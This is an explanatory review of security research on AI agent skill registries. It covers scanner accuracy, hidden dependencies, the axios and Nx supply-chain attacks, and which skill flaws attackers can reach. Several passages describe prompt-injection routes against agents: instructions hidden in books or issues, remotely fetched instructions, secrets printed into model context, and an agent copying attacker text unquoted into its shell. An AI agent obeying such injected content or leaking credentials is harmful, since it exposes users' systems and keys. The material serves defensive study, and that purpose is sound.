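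Scanners also disagree because they look for different things. ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, uses a language model to give each skill a final verdict based on the scanner results and other information. Of the 206 skills it classified as malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector 6.8%. Of the 25,504 it classified as suspicious, VirusTotal had flagged only 12.7% and SkillSpector 75.3%. VirusTotal mostly finds malware in bundled files, while SkillSpector warns about broad powers and behaviour that the description doesn't disclose. These figures can't show which scanner is right, because ClawScan's verdicts are automated and draw on the scanners' own results.

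Scanners can disagree for good reasons. One ClawHub skill copies meeting notes to the user's computer using the user's existing login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but the final verdict was clean because the skill discloses what it does. A remote control for Roku televisions, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer, got a "suspicious" verdict. It works as described, but it also accepts commands through channels the author had barely disclosed.

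Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the registry skills.sh and also found low agreement. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five. Flag rates ranged from 3.79% to 41.93% across the scanners that the two marketplaces used. A single scanner's rate can also change quickly. VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills that Holzbauer and colleagues checked in March, but 7.75% in Koc and colleagues' data from the end of May. The registry's rapid growth, the removal of flagged skills and changes in VirusTotal could each explain part of the drop.

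### Comparing scanners with human judgement

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared ClawHub's scanners with human reviewers. In June, VirusTotal, static analysis and a scanner based on a language model disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three covered. Two security specialists reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and settled their differences by discussion. They judged whether each skill deserved a closer look by a human, which is a broader standard than whether it is malicious.

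The language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills that deserved a flag, and the reviewers agreed with 67% of its flags. VirusTotal caught 25%, and the reviewers agreed with 51% of its flags. For static analysis, the figures were 22% and 75%. Of the skills that no scanner had flagged, 24% deserved a flag. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files had not changed since an archived copy from March, so these percentages may not hold for ClawHub as a whole.

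In a larger test, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 scanner set-ups in *MalSkillBench* on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. They generated 3,214 of the malicious skills and checked in a sandbox that each one worked. Another 703 came from public registries. Sentry's scanner, with its language model switched on, caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 benign ones. VirusTotal flagged only 4 benign skills but caught 21.6% of the malicious ones.

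VirusTotal did far better on the 703 real skills, catching 87.9%. Most of these delivered known kinds of malware, and two accounts had published 81% of them. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the malware-delivery skills but only 3 of the 33 that stole passwords or keys. A buyer who compared scanners only on the real skills would rank VirusTotal near the top, but might get little warning of a different kind of attack.

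### Why most alarms can be false

When malicious skills are rare, most of a scanner's alarms can be false even if it classifies most skills correctly. In a test on 100 malicious and 100 benign skills, Wang and colleagues' tool caught 92% of the malicious ones and flagged 5% of the benign ones. In a hypothetical registry of 100,000 skills, 200 of them malicious, those rates would produce 184 correct alarms and 4,990 false ones. Only 3.6% of the alarms would be correct.

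The same calculation gives these results for other scanners, using Guo and colleagues' test for the first three and Help Net Security's figures for SkillDetonate:

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, of 200 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 43 | 100 | 30% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 173 | 15,469 | 1.1% |
| Sentry, with language model | 197 | 23,378 | 0.8% |
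| SkillDetonate | 174 | 1,996 | 8% |
| Wang and colleagues' tool | 184 | 4,990 | 3.6% |

A scanner that catches 92% of malicious skills would have to flag fewer than 2 in every 1,000 harmless ones for half its alarms to be correct.

Wang and colleagues' tool did much better than this on real registries, where 400 of its 620 alarms (65%) were correct. They attribute the drop from 95% in their balanced test to the rarity of malicious skills. But rarity alone would have caused a far steeper drop, so ordinary skills must set off the tool much less often than the 100 benign skills in the test did. The 220 false alarms were about 0.15% of the skills scanned. A test can therefore make a tool look better or worse than it is, so a registry needs to measure false alarms on its own skills.

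Running scanners in stages also reduces the problem. In Liu and colleagues' study, confirmed malicious skills made up 0.16% of the full collection, 3.7% of the candidates that reached the sandbox, and 21% of those that behaved suspiciously there. Each stage left fewer harmless skills for the next, more resource-intensive one. However, any malicious skills among the 94,093 that the first stage cleared never reached the sandbox.

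### Three gaps that better scanners would not close

Even a scanner that interpreted every file in a component correctly would miss evidence that is in another component's files or does not yet exist when it scans, as well as harm that arises only when components interact.

In real attacks, the evidence is often in another component's files. Of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from registries, 607 included instructions for the user or agent to install a supposed prerequisite first. The harmful program was in that prerequisite, and the skill looked like an ordinary tool. A scanner may recognise a suspicious name or link in the instructions, but it has to fetch the program to examine it. In the sales-report example, a scan of the charting skill's folder would likewise not cover the code inside the plotting package.

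A skill that fetches instructions or code when it runs may load content that did not exist when the skill was scanned. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that regularly checks the site for new instructions and downloads them. Whoever controls the site could redirect the agents of its 1.5 million users without changing the copy that a registry had scanned. The researchers found unverifiable remote dependencies of this general kind in 2.9% of ClawHub skills. Ordinary web content poses a similar problem, since an attacker can post a prompt injection on a forum long after a scanner has approved the skill that reads it.

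Harm that arises only when components interact may leave no evidence in any single component. A customer's message can pass through the report-writing skill into an outgoing email only once the developer has connected the email server, so examining the skill or the server alone, however closely, would not reveal this route. Some newer scanners therefore examine several installed skills together.

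## What do skills depend on, and how much of it is hidden?

The developer in the sales-report example chose a report-writing skill and also got a charting skill, a plotting package and everything that package requires, without seeing a list of them. Jia and colleagues wrote SkillDepAnalyzer, a program that reconstructs such lists from the text of skills, and ran it on 1,434,046 public skills.

### Skills, packages and services

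Jia and colleagues sort dependencies into three channels: other skills, software packages and outside services, such as an MCP server or a website that supplies data to programs. They put all three in one graph because a chain of dependencies often crosses between channels. If the charting skill fetched exchange rates from a website, the report-writing skill would depend on that website too.

Under the Agent Skills specification, scripts should only "be self-contained or clearly document dependencies", and the skill's author chooses the form of that documentation. In *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, Zhu and Wang (2026) examined 549 skills in Anthropic's and OpenAI's public repositories and found that none had a header field for dependencies. In OpenAI's repository, 67 skills linked to files outside their own folders,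 so copying one of those folders alone would leave the linked files behind.

Readers can't rely on SKILL.md even to learn which files are in a skill's folder. Of the 526 skills that came with extra files, only 21 listed all of them in SKILL.md.

### How SkillDepAnalyzer works

SkillDepAnalyzer begins by looking for evidence of what a skill depends on. It separates the header of SKILL.md from the body, then searches both for dependency fields, installation commands, imported packages, and mentions of other skills or servers.

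It then rates the strength of each clue. A command that installs a package is strong evidence, but a package name in a sentence is weak because it may only be an example. The program accepts such a name only if it exactly matches one in the package registry and the surrounding text suggests a requirement. For skills, it looks for a matching repository or file path as well as a name, because 58.73% of skills share their name with at least one other. The program keeps doubtful clues as annotations but doesn't count them as dependencies.

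The program sorts the accepted clues into the three channels. For a package, it checks what is installed on the local machine or queries the package registry to find which other packages that package requires. For a skill, it finds the best match in its collection, analyses that skill in the same way and adds the results to the root's graph. It keeps a list of skills it has already visited, so two skills that refer to each other don't cause an endless loop. It records services but does not trace their dependencies.

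The result is a SkillBOM, a bill of materials that treats skills as components and keeps the evidence for each dependency. Other programs can convert it to SPDX or CycloneDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials. A SkillBOM for the report-writing skill would list the charting skill, the plotting package and that package's requirements. It would leave out the email server, which no skill mentions.

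*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a similar document, also compatible with CycloneDX, that adds each component's permissions, known vulnerabilities and a trust score. This document would be more useful to a security team, but its definition assumes that each skill's requirements are already known, and finding them is most of the work SkillDepAnalyzer does.

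### How accurate the reconstruction is

Jia and colleagues tested the program on 500 skill documents. Two researchers independently marked the dependencies in each, then discussed the 11 records they disagreed on. They ended up with 1,586 dependencies.

SkillDepAnalyzer had a precision of 0.92, meaning that 92% of the dependencies it reported were real, and a recall of 0.98, meaning that it reported 98% of the real dependencies. Its F1 score was 0.95. F1 combines the two measures as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

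| Tool | Precision, packages only | Recall, packages only | F1, packages only | F1, all three channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillDepAnalyzer | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Microsoft sbom-tool | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro, a language model | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Syft | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

Microsoft's tool was the best of the five conventional SBOM generators, but it still missed 44% of the package dependencies. The last column puts those generators at a disadvantage because they weren't designed to find skills or services. The language model could look for packages, skills and services, but it often reported things that were related to the skill's subject but weren't dependencies.

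The test is less useful for measuring how often the program finds a dependency where there isn't one, because Jia and colleagues chose documents likely to contain many dependencies. The 500 documents average more than three each, while almost two-thirds of skills in the full collection have none that the program could detect. Across that collection, even a low rate of such errors would add many false dependencies.

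A second test used 100 skills whose dependencies ran three to five levels deep. Precision (0.98) and recall (0.93) were reassuringly high, but the test scored each link in the graph separately. When the program follows a wrong link, it also imports all the dependencies beyond it, so one mistake near the root can add hundreds of components.

### What 1.4 million skills depend on

The skills came from SkillsMP, which listed 1,640,440 on 6 June 2026. Jia and colleagues managed to download 87.4% of them. Almost all had a name and a description, but only 20.12% included a version and 11.25% a licence.

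SkillDepAnalyzer found that 36.60% of the skills depended directly on at least one other component. Only 1.40% had a header field that could declare a dependency, such as "dependencies" or "requires". Even if all of that 1.40% had dependencies, about 96% of the skills with dependencies would lack such a field.

| Direct dependency on | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Another skill | 127,891 | 8.92% |
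| A package | 221,925 | 15.48% |
| A service | 319,013 | 22.25% |
| At least one of these | 524,802 | 36.60% |
| All three | 11,041 | 0.77% |

Services are the most common kind of dependency. They are also the hardest to inspect because their code runs on someone else's computers. Dependencies on other skills are the least common, at 8.92%, but that figure understates their importance because each reused skill adds its own packages and services.

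Reuse is also very uneven. The Gini coefficient measures this inequality: it is 0 when every component has the same number of dependents and close to 1 when a few components have nearly all of them. Jia and colleagues calculated 0.925 for skills and 0.944 for packages, compared with an earlier figure of 0.87 for npm. Yet the 20 most reused skills account for only 14.12% of the links between skills, and the 20 most reused packages for about 8.8% of the links to packages. The high coefficients must therefore be due in large part to the many components that hardly anyone reuses. A registry that reviewed only the 20 most reused skills would leave about 86% of the links between skills unchecked.

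### Amplification

One measure of how far a root's dependencies spread is amplification, the number of transitive dependencies divided by the number of direct ones. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, defines it as

amplification = transitive dependencies ÷ max(direct dependencies, 1)

The "max" prevents division by zero when a root has no direct dependencies of the kind in question.

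A skill called windows-95-web-designer depends directly on three other skills and names no packages. Following those three skills leads to a graph of 1,938 components, of which 1,935 are transitive dependencies, or 645 for each direct one.

Of the 1,938 components, 1,754 are packages. The root names no package itself, so its package amplification is 1,754 ÷ 1. This is the highest package amplification in the study, but it is just the number of packages.

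Such cases are rare. The median skill has an amplification of 0.5, meaning half as many transitive dependencies as direct ones. Amplification is 23 at the 90th percentile and 130.5 at the 99th, with a maximum of 979. Jia and colleagues inspected some of the extreme cases and found that many are skills that coordinate a workflow by naming a few other skills to do the work, which in turn depend on others.

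Arafat measured 50 popular projects in each of ten package ecosystems. The mean was 1.50 for PyPI, 4.32 for npm and 24.70 for Maven, the main registry for Java, where one project reached 198.5. A few huge values can raise a mean, so these means aren't directly comparable with the median for skills. The skills collection is also thousands of times larger, so its higher maximum is unsurprising.

The graph's 1,938 components are closer to an upper limit on what one root can bring in than to the number an agent installs each time someone asks for a web page in the style of Windows 95. Jia and colleagues count optional dependencies as well as required ones, and an agent usually opens a skill only when a task calls for it. But the user doesn't control which parts of the graph the agent follows, so a reviewer can't safely ignore the parts a given task may not use.

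### Packages that the root never names

Jia and colleagues also counted how many of the packages in these graphs came only through other skills. This was true of 71.87% of package exposures for npm and 73.33% for PyPI, where an exposure is one package in one root's graph. Larger graphs count for more, so these percentages don't mean that 7 in 10 skills inherit packages. The web-designer skill alone could contribute 1,754 exposures, all inherited.

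For example, 1,495 skills in the collection depend directly on rimraf, a package that deletes files and folders, and another 5,160 get it only through a skill they reuse. If someone found a serious flaw in rimraf, a search of each skill's own text would find only the skills that depend on it directly.

### Skills that depend on one another

Some skills refer to each other in a circle. A skill for searching security records in Microsoft Defender refers agents to another skill, detection-engineering, for the general design of detection rules. The skills detection-engineering, microsoft-sentinel and threat-hunting all refer to one another, so an agent that starts with any of the three may end up using all of them. The largest example that Jia and colleagues describe is a set of 140 skills about keeping bitcoins safe that refer to one another.

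They found that 30.41% of "root skills with dependencies" have at least one skill in such a cycle in their graphs. If the base is the 127,891 skills that depend on another skill, that is about 38,900 roots, or 2.7% of the whole collection. The base can't be all 524,802 skills with any kind of dependency, because 30.41% of those is about 159,600, more than the number that depend on another skill.

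Clusters make review harder, because approving one member may in practice mean approving the others, and a fix to one can require changes elsewhere. They aren't necessarily a sign of danger, though. The 140 bitcoin skills belong to a single suite in one repository, so a user who trusts its maintainers isn't relying on 140 unrelated authors.

### Copies

Copied skills create a dependency that these graphs don't show. If the developer's agent copies the charting skill into a project folder, the copy needn't include a record of its source. The copy works without the original, but someone has to notice any later fix to the original and copy it over.

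Such copies are very common. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,797,117 SKILL.md files from GitHub in July 2026, of which only 1,877,981 had distinct texts. In Jia and colleagues' collection, only 0.52% of records were identical files. SkillsMP probably leaves out most exact copies, so counts based on its listings would understate how many projects hold a given skill.

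*Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) used the change histories of GitHub projects to work out who had copied skills from whom. Only 20.9% of copies adopted a later edit to their source. In earlier research that Seddik cites, 47% to 84% of copied code files adopted security fixes from the original. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since a developer has less reason to copy a reworded sentence than a security fix. Seddik's method also tends to credit a large catalogue instead of the author. It identified the true source in only 26.7% of the 1,534 folders where an installer had recorded it.

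Most copies evidently don't keep up with changes to the original, and weaknesses can persist in them. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) searched 137,470 skills for ones similar to 938 that contained security-relevant code. It found 6,376 related skills by 2,301 authors. These are candidates for inspection, because a skill can resemble a weak one without sharing its weakness.

### The axios and Nx attacks

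To see how problems spread through dependencies, Jia and colleagues traced several packages that attackers had compromised, including axios and Nx.

Axios is a JavaScript library for making web requests, with more than 100 million downloads a week. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) includes the maintainer's account of how attackers compromised the library. The attackers posed as a company founder, invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and arranged a video call. During the call, a message said some software was out of date. The supposed update gave the attackers access to the maintainer's computer and npm account. They published a malicious version of axios at 00:21 UTC on 31 March 2026 and another about 40 minutes later. Npm removed both at 03:15.

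The attack on axios closely resembled the one on event-stream. Veracode's *Breaking Down the Axios Supply Chain Attack* compared one malicious version with the release before it and found all 85 source files identical, so a scanner that read only the source code of axios would have found nothing new. The attackers had changed only the manifest, adding one line that required a package called plain-crypto-js. That package downloaded more malicious programs from the attackers' servers, according to *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026), an alert from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

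The attack on Nx, a build tool with about 6 million installs a week, came earlier, on 26 August 2025. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity* that an attacker proposed a change to the project with shell commands in its title. An automated check ran those commands with the project's permissions, which eventually let the attacker steal the token for publishing to npm. The malicious versions of Nx stayed online for about four hours. They searched users' computers for sensitive data, tried to use AI tools installed there, such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded what they found to public GitHub repositories.

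Jia and colleagues collected the skills more than two months after npm removed the malicious axios versions and more than nine months after the Nx attack. A skill that depended on axios in June 2026 would normally have received a clean version. The figures for these packages therefore show how far a similar attack could spread, not how many skills were infected.

How far it would spread depends on whether skills pin their dependencies to specific versions. Jia and colleagues found installation instructions that named no version, but they don't say how many of the affected skills this applies to. Missing lockfiles make spread more likely, and *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* found that 69.6% of ClawHub's npm-based skills had no lockfile.

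### How warning signs spread

For each warning sign, Jia and colleagues counted how many root skills had it anywhere in their graphs, and how many of those had it only through a dependency. The last column below compares the affected roots with all 1,434,046 skills.

| Warning sign | Affected roots | Only through a dependency | Share of affected roots | Affected roots as a share of all skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
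| Downloads and runs remote code | 6,097 | 3,888 | 63.77% | 0.43% |
| Dangerous code patterns | 3,342 | 2,621 | 78.43% | 0.23% |
| Prompt injection patterns | 1,413 | 913 | 64.61% | 0.10% |
| Sends out passwords or keys | 1,189 | 812 | 68.29% | 0.08% |
| Exposes secrets | 577 | 377 | 65.34% | 0.04% |
| Installs a backdoor or keeps itself running | 454 | 273 | 60.13% | 0.03% |
| Skill publicly reported as malicious | 194 | 26 | 13.40% | 0.01% |
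| Axios | 3,413 | 3,345 | 98.01% | 0.24% |
| Nx | 81 | 53 | 65.43% | 0.006% |
| MCP server publicly reported as vulnerable or malicious | 29 | 27 | 93.10% | 0.002% |

Only 68 of the 3,413 roots with axios in their graphs depend on it directly. For the six families of text and code patterns, between 60% and 78% of affected roots have the pattern only in a dependency. The paper's text says that about 13.40% "of skills" inherit a malicious label, but this is also a share of affected roots (26 of 194), and those 26 are about 1 in 55,000 of all skills.

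Some cases are clearly serious. The researchers found copies of clawhub1, a skill previously reported as malicious, in a repository called elsamultiskillagent, where other skills could depend on them. They reported this to the repository's developers. They also found a skill that still referred to the fake Postmark server, and other skills in the same repository depended on that skill without naming the server.

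### What the warning signs can support

The larger numbers are much weaker evidence of danger. Jia and colleagues describe the patterns as "audit signals rather than confirmed vulnerabilities" and checked only key cases by hand. Such rules often flag harmless text, as the scanner comparisons showed.

The same signal can also be counted many times. One skill for managing GitHub repositories matched the patterns for running remote code and appeared in the graphs of 47 roots. For 44 of them, the match came only through a dependency. One file therefore accounts for 44 affected roots, and if it is harmless, all 44 are false alarms.

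A package's presence in the graph is even weaker evidence of risk, because a flaw in the package matters only if an attacker can reach it. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats* found that input from an agent reached the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of skills with a known dependency flaw. Counts of powerful services don't establish risk on their own either. Jia and colleagues found 3,566 roots whose graphs included authority over code repositories or issue trackers, 2,600 of them only through a dependency. Many developers want an agent to have that authority, though they might also want to know which skill introduced it.

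Public reports of malice were the signal with the best evidence and the one that dependencies hid least often. Of the 194 affected roots, 168 would have matched without their dependencies. Checking the root's own files therefore catches most cases in which someone has already identified a skill as malicious.

The results also don't show that file-level scanners would miss the hidden patterns. The researchers found the skill patterns by searching the skills in their own collection, so a scanner that applied the same rules to each file separately would have found the same matches. But it would have attached each warning to the skill that contained the pattern. The developer in the sales-report example would see a clean result for the report-writing skill, and any warning about the charting skill would appear on a page the developer had no reason to open.

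## Which vulnerabilities in skills can an attacker reach through the agent?

A flaw in a component is reachable when attacker-controlled input can get to it while the agent uses the component. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues measured this for the skills on ClawHub. Their results differed greatly between a skill's packages, its own scripts and the agent that runs it.

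The study covers only vulnerable skills, not malicious ones. In its threat model, the attacker can write a web page, document or email that the agent will read, and can inspect the skill's published code. The attacker can't change the skill, the registry, the user's request or the model.

### How the study worked

The researchers ran automatic detectors over all 48,682 skills that ClawHub listed in March 2026. They designed the detectors to miss as little as possible, accepting many false alarms, and then manually reviewed all 3,428 cases that the four main detectors flagged. They reproduced 40 flagged cases in a sandbox, using fake passwords and a harmless test command. Finally, they had a live agent use 200 other flagged skills while it read content they had planted the test command in.

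### Sources, sinks and sanitizers

Suppose the charting skill's script takes a title for the graph and puts it into a command that starts a drawing program. The title is a source, a point where outside input enters the script. The call that runs the command is a sink, an operation that can do harm if an attacker controls its input. A sanitizer is an effective check between the two, such as a rule that the title may contain only letters, digits and spaces.

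Suppose a colleague's email asks for a graph titled "Sales & costs". The shell, the program that reads and runs command lines, treats an "&" outside quotation marks as the end of a command. If the script has no sanitizer, the shell draws a graph titled "Sales" and then looks for a program named "costs". It finds none, so the only damage is a badly labelled graph, but the email's writer has accidentally chosen a command that the developer's computer tried to run.

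Li and colleagues define a flaw as a case where data can flow from a source to a sink without passing through a sanitizer. For a skill's own code, the sources are the inputs that the agent supplies, and the sinks are calls that run a shell command or execute text as code. For a package with a CVE, the sink is the vulnerable function. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) applies the same analysis to MCP servers, whose inputs a model also writes.

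Such a flow doesn't guarantee that an attack on the skill will work, because the attacker never calls the skill directly. The agent reads some content c, which the attacker controls, together with the user's request and SKILL.md, and builds a command A(c) from them. The attack succeeds if running A(c) also runs the attacker's command. It may fail if the model rewords the title, leaves it out or refuses the task.

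### Packages with known CVEs

Most ClawHub skills declare no packages, and the scanner could examine only 3,188 that did. Among those whose package versions it could determine, 49.6% used at least one version with a known CVE. That came to 1,555 skills, or 3.2% of the registry, not counting packages that a skill mentions only in its prose. *What Is Under the Hood?* (2026) found such dependencies in a larger share, 80.0%, of 494 software projects for the construction industry, but whole applications probably use more packages than a typical skill.

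Of the 1,555 skills, 78.3% had at least one CVE that was already public when the author published the skill. Counted once per skill, these CVEs had been public for a median of 676 days, and a fixed release of the package nearly always existed. In npm, by contrast, earlier researchers found that 93% of CVEs had entered programs' dependencies before anyone disclosed them.

That comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the npm figure counts individual flaws and the 78.3% counts skills with at least one. Of the individual flaws in skills, 58.5% were public when the skill came out, which is still far more than npm's 7%. The scanner also had to choose a version when an author gave only a package's name, so the safer figure is the one for skills whose authors had pinned the vulnerable version. Of those skills, 57.1% had a CVE that was public at publication.

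Five people account for 1,158 of the 1,350 vulnerable versions pinned exactly in Python skills. Each had saved a list of everything installed in their system's Python environment and published it with their skills. One of these lists, which its author copied into 40 skills, accounts for 1,092 of the pinned versions. That author probably never chose most of the packages on it.

Skill authors rarely fixed these flaws. Six months later, Li and colleagues scanned the 1,279 affected skills that ClawHub still listed. 88.7% of the advisories (notices of a flaw and the versions it affects) still applied, and authors had upgraded or removed the package in only 1.7% of cases. Yet 55% of the affected skills had received a new version in that time, so many authors were still working on them.

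Skill authors seem to respond to more specific warnings. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of skills on SkillsMP, reports that 91.6% of the cases in which a password or key was written into the skill itself were fixed after disclosure. A leaked key is an obvious problem with an obvious remedy, unlike an old version number in a list of 127 packages.

### How many of those CVEs an agent can reach

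For each advisory, the researchers recorded which function contained the flaw, what input would trigger it and any other conditions required, then checked each skill against that record. There were 21,012 pairs of a skill and a CVE across the 1,555 skills. In only 24% of these pairs, the skill loaded the affected package when it ran. In another 9,239, the skill declared the package but never used it, and the remaining pairs involved packages for development or testing.

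A dependency scanner would flag 1,555 skills, but input from the agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 47 of them, or 3.0%. The danger is smaller than even this figure suggests. In 15 of the 47, the flaw can leak login details through a web library called requests, but only if the user keeps a particular file of saved passwords. Many of the other flaws can only crash or hang the skill. Only five of the 47 skills, or about 1 in 300 of those flagged, had the types of flaw that matter most for an agent, such as one that lets an attacker run code or read files outside the intended folder.

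The researchers also tested 14 dependency cases in the sandbox and could not exploit any of them through the agent's input. They acknowledge that 14 cases are too few to give a rate, but the result agrees with their review of the whole registry.

Ordinary software shows much the same pattern. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) checked a set of scanner alerts by hand and found that 92.0% were false, mainly because the program never ran the vulnerable code. An automatic analysis of which functions call which removed 61.9% of the false alerts. A registry could filter its alerts in the same way, although vulnerability databases often don't name the affected function in machine-readable form.

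Reachability is little help in judging the risk from malicious packages, however. The poisoned axios release could do harm as soon as someone installed it, whether or not any skill called a particular function. Li and colleagues therefore excluded three advisories about malicious releases. A long list of packages gives attackers more targets to compromise, but it is a poor measure of how many known flaws they can use today.

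### Flaws in a skill's own scripts

The detectors flagged 848 skills whose own code might pass the agent's input to a dangerous sink, and the reviewers confirmed 315 of them. Most of the confirmed skills build a shell command from unchecked text, as the charting script does. Most of the false alarms were mistakes in the automatic analysis, and in another 111 the attacker couldn't control the source of the input.

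A second researcher labelled all 848 cases independently, and the two researchers agreed reasonably well but far from fully (Cohen's kappa = 0.645). They disagreed mostly about whether the agent or the person who installed the skill would set environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts.

The figure of 315 is still a lower bound. The detector initially skipped two types of JavaScript file, and checking those confirmed another 32 vulnerable skills. It also covered only Python and JavaScript, but 14.1% of ClawHub's skills include shell scripts.

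In the sandbox, 21 of the 22 flaws in skills' own code let the test command run. The exception was a database query protected by a working input check. This means that little stops an attacker once the input reaches the flawed code. The result doesn't show what share of such flaws an agent would trigger, because the researchers picked cases to cover different types of flaw and supplied the input themselves.

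One of the confirmed skills analyses e-books. Its author designed it to send excerpts to a language model, which writes a short program for finding the chapters, and then to run that program. If the program fails, the skill is also designed to send the error back to the model and try again, up to three more times. Anyone who can hide an instruction in the book's text can influence the program, which has access to the user's login keys.

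Sometimes the weakness is in the skill's instructions. Gandhi and colleagues found a skill in the repository of Streamlit, a tool for building web applications, that instructs the agent to implement features described in the project's issues, treat the details of the issue as the specification and "Be fully autonomous". An attacker who can write the issue can therefore direct the agent's work. An analysis of data flows in scripts could miss this weakness because it doesn't depend on faulty code. Instructions can also direct the agent to pass outside content to a vulnerable script. Li and colleagues found SKILL.md instructions to pass user or external content to the script in 9.6% of flagged skills, compared with 4.1% of the others.

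Researchers find much higher rates of vulnerable skills when they count weak instructions as well as weak code. In *SkillSecurer*, Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) had a language model examine 954 popular skills from skills.sh, and it flagged 17.6%. Three reviewers checked 100 of its findings, and at least two of them confirmed 84. Li and colleagues confirmed vulnerabilities in 315 skills, only 0.6% of ClawHub, but they counted just two types of coding flaw. Mecca and colleagues also counted excessive permissions, unsafe downloads and instructions that outsiders could exploit.

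### Install instructions and printed secrets

Skills also have weaknesses that scanners for ordinary packages don't look for. One is a risky instruction in SKILL.md that the agent may carry out itself, such as downloading a script and running it immediately.

Li and colleagues searched skills for twelve risky patterns. The search matched 3,440 SKILL.md files, many of them because they contained security warnings. After checking samples by hand, the researchers estimated that about 910 skills have a genuine risky pattern in SKILL.md. Only about 40 have one in an installation script, where a conventional scanner would look. Of the matches for instructions to download and run a script, 95.0% were genuine under an installation heading, but only 48.2% were genuine elsewhere. The researchers didn't test how often agents follow these instructions, so 910 is an estimate of how many skills expose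 an agent to them.

The other weakness is a script that prints a password or key, perhaps for debugging. In ordinary software the secret might end up in a log file on the same machine, but in a skill it enters the model's context, where an attacker could later use prompt injection to instruct the model to send it to them.

The reviewers confirmed only 22 such leaks among 433 likely cases, and a sample of less likely ones suggested about 125 more. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* found the problem more common on SkillsMP, where debugging output made up 73.5% of the credential vulnerabilities. According to Li and colleagues, that study confirmed 352 leaks of this kind in 17,022 skills, or about 2%. The study ran the skills, which reveals secrets that appear only during use, so the difference in method may explain more of the gap than the difference between registries.

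### Why CVE counts point to the wrong skills

| Weakness | Skills flagged | Confirmed by reviewers | Worked in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package with a known CVE | 1,555 | 47 reachable | 0 of 14 |
| Flaw in the skill's own code | 848 | 315 | 21 of 22 |
| Instruction in SKILL.md to download and run a script | 727 | 445 | Not tested |
| Secret printed to the model's context | 433 | 22 | 3 of 4 |

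If a registry ranked its skills by number of CVEs, its reviewers would mostly check skills in the first row and miss most of those in the second. Only 36 skills had both a confirmed flaw in their own code and a package with a known CVE, so nearly nine in ten of the skills with flawed scripts would have a clean dependency report.

The researchers checked all 36 skills to see whether a weak script gave attackers a way into a weak package, which could have made the two flaws more dangerous together. In 34 of them, the attacker's input never reached the package's flaw, and in the other two it could only cause a crash.

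In total, 381 skills, under 1% of the ClawHub registry, had a reachable CVE, a confirmed code flaw or a printed secret. Their median download count was slightly above the median for the whole registry, and 83% of them were still listed six months later.

### What happened with a live agent

The sandbox tests were based on the assumption that the attacker's input would reach the skill. To test this, Li and colleagues gave 200 flagged skills to an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agent had a tool that passed its command lines to a shell. The researchers put their test command into a field of outside content, such as the destination in a travel request. In some trials they also added an instruction to copy the field exactly.

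The test command ran for 97 of the 200 skills (48.5%). But in 95 of those 97 cases, the agent had copied the attacker's text into its own command line without suitable quotation marks, so the shell interpreted the text before the skill started.

The graph title is an example of this. To use the charting skill, the agent writes a command line with the script's name followed by the title. If the title "Sales & costs" is unquoted, the agent's shell splits the command line at the "&". The script receives only "Sales", so even a perfect sanitizer inside the script would find nothing wrong. This is the agent-shell route, and it can exist even when the skill has no flaw.

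The outcomes for the 200 skills show how little the skill's own code mattered:

| Outcome | Reviewers had confirmed a flaw | Reviewers had found no such flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Command ran at the skill's own flaw | 10 | 0 |
| Command ran elsewhere, nearly always in the agent's shell | 31 | 56 |
| Input reached the sink, but a missing package stopped it | 13 | 5 |
| A check inside the skill blocked it | 3 | 15 |
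| The agent could not reach the sink | 13 | 54 |
| Total | 70 | 130 |

The attacker's command ran for 59% of the skills with a confirmed flaw and for 43% of those without one.

### The paired control

To check that the shell was responsible, the researchers reran the 97 successful attacks under two conditions. In one, the agent kept its shell tool. In the other, it had a tool that takes a program name and a list of separate arguments and starts the program directly. No shell processes the arguments, so "Sales & costs" would reach the script as an ordinary title.

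Of the 97 attacks, 92 (94.8%) worked again with the shell and only 10 (10.3%) without it. Those 10 also worked with the shell, and reviewers had confirmed a flaw in each skill involved. The skills and the container were the same in both conditions, so the shell is by far the most likely reason the other 82 worked.

Attacks reached a flaw in the skill itself in 10 of the 200 skills (5.0%). This is a lower bound, because the researchers didn't repeat the 18 runs that a missing package had stopped. Counting every successful attack as a flaw in a skill would give 48.5%.

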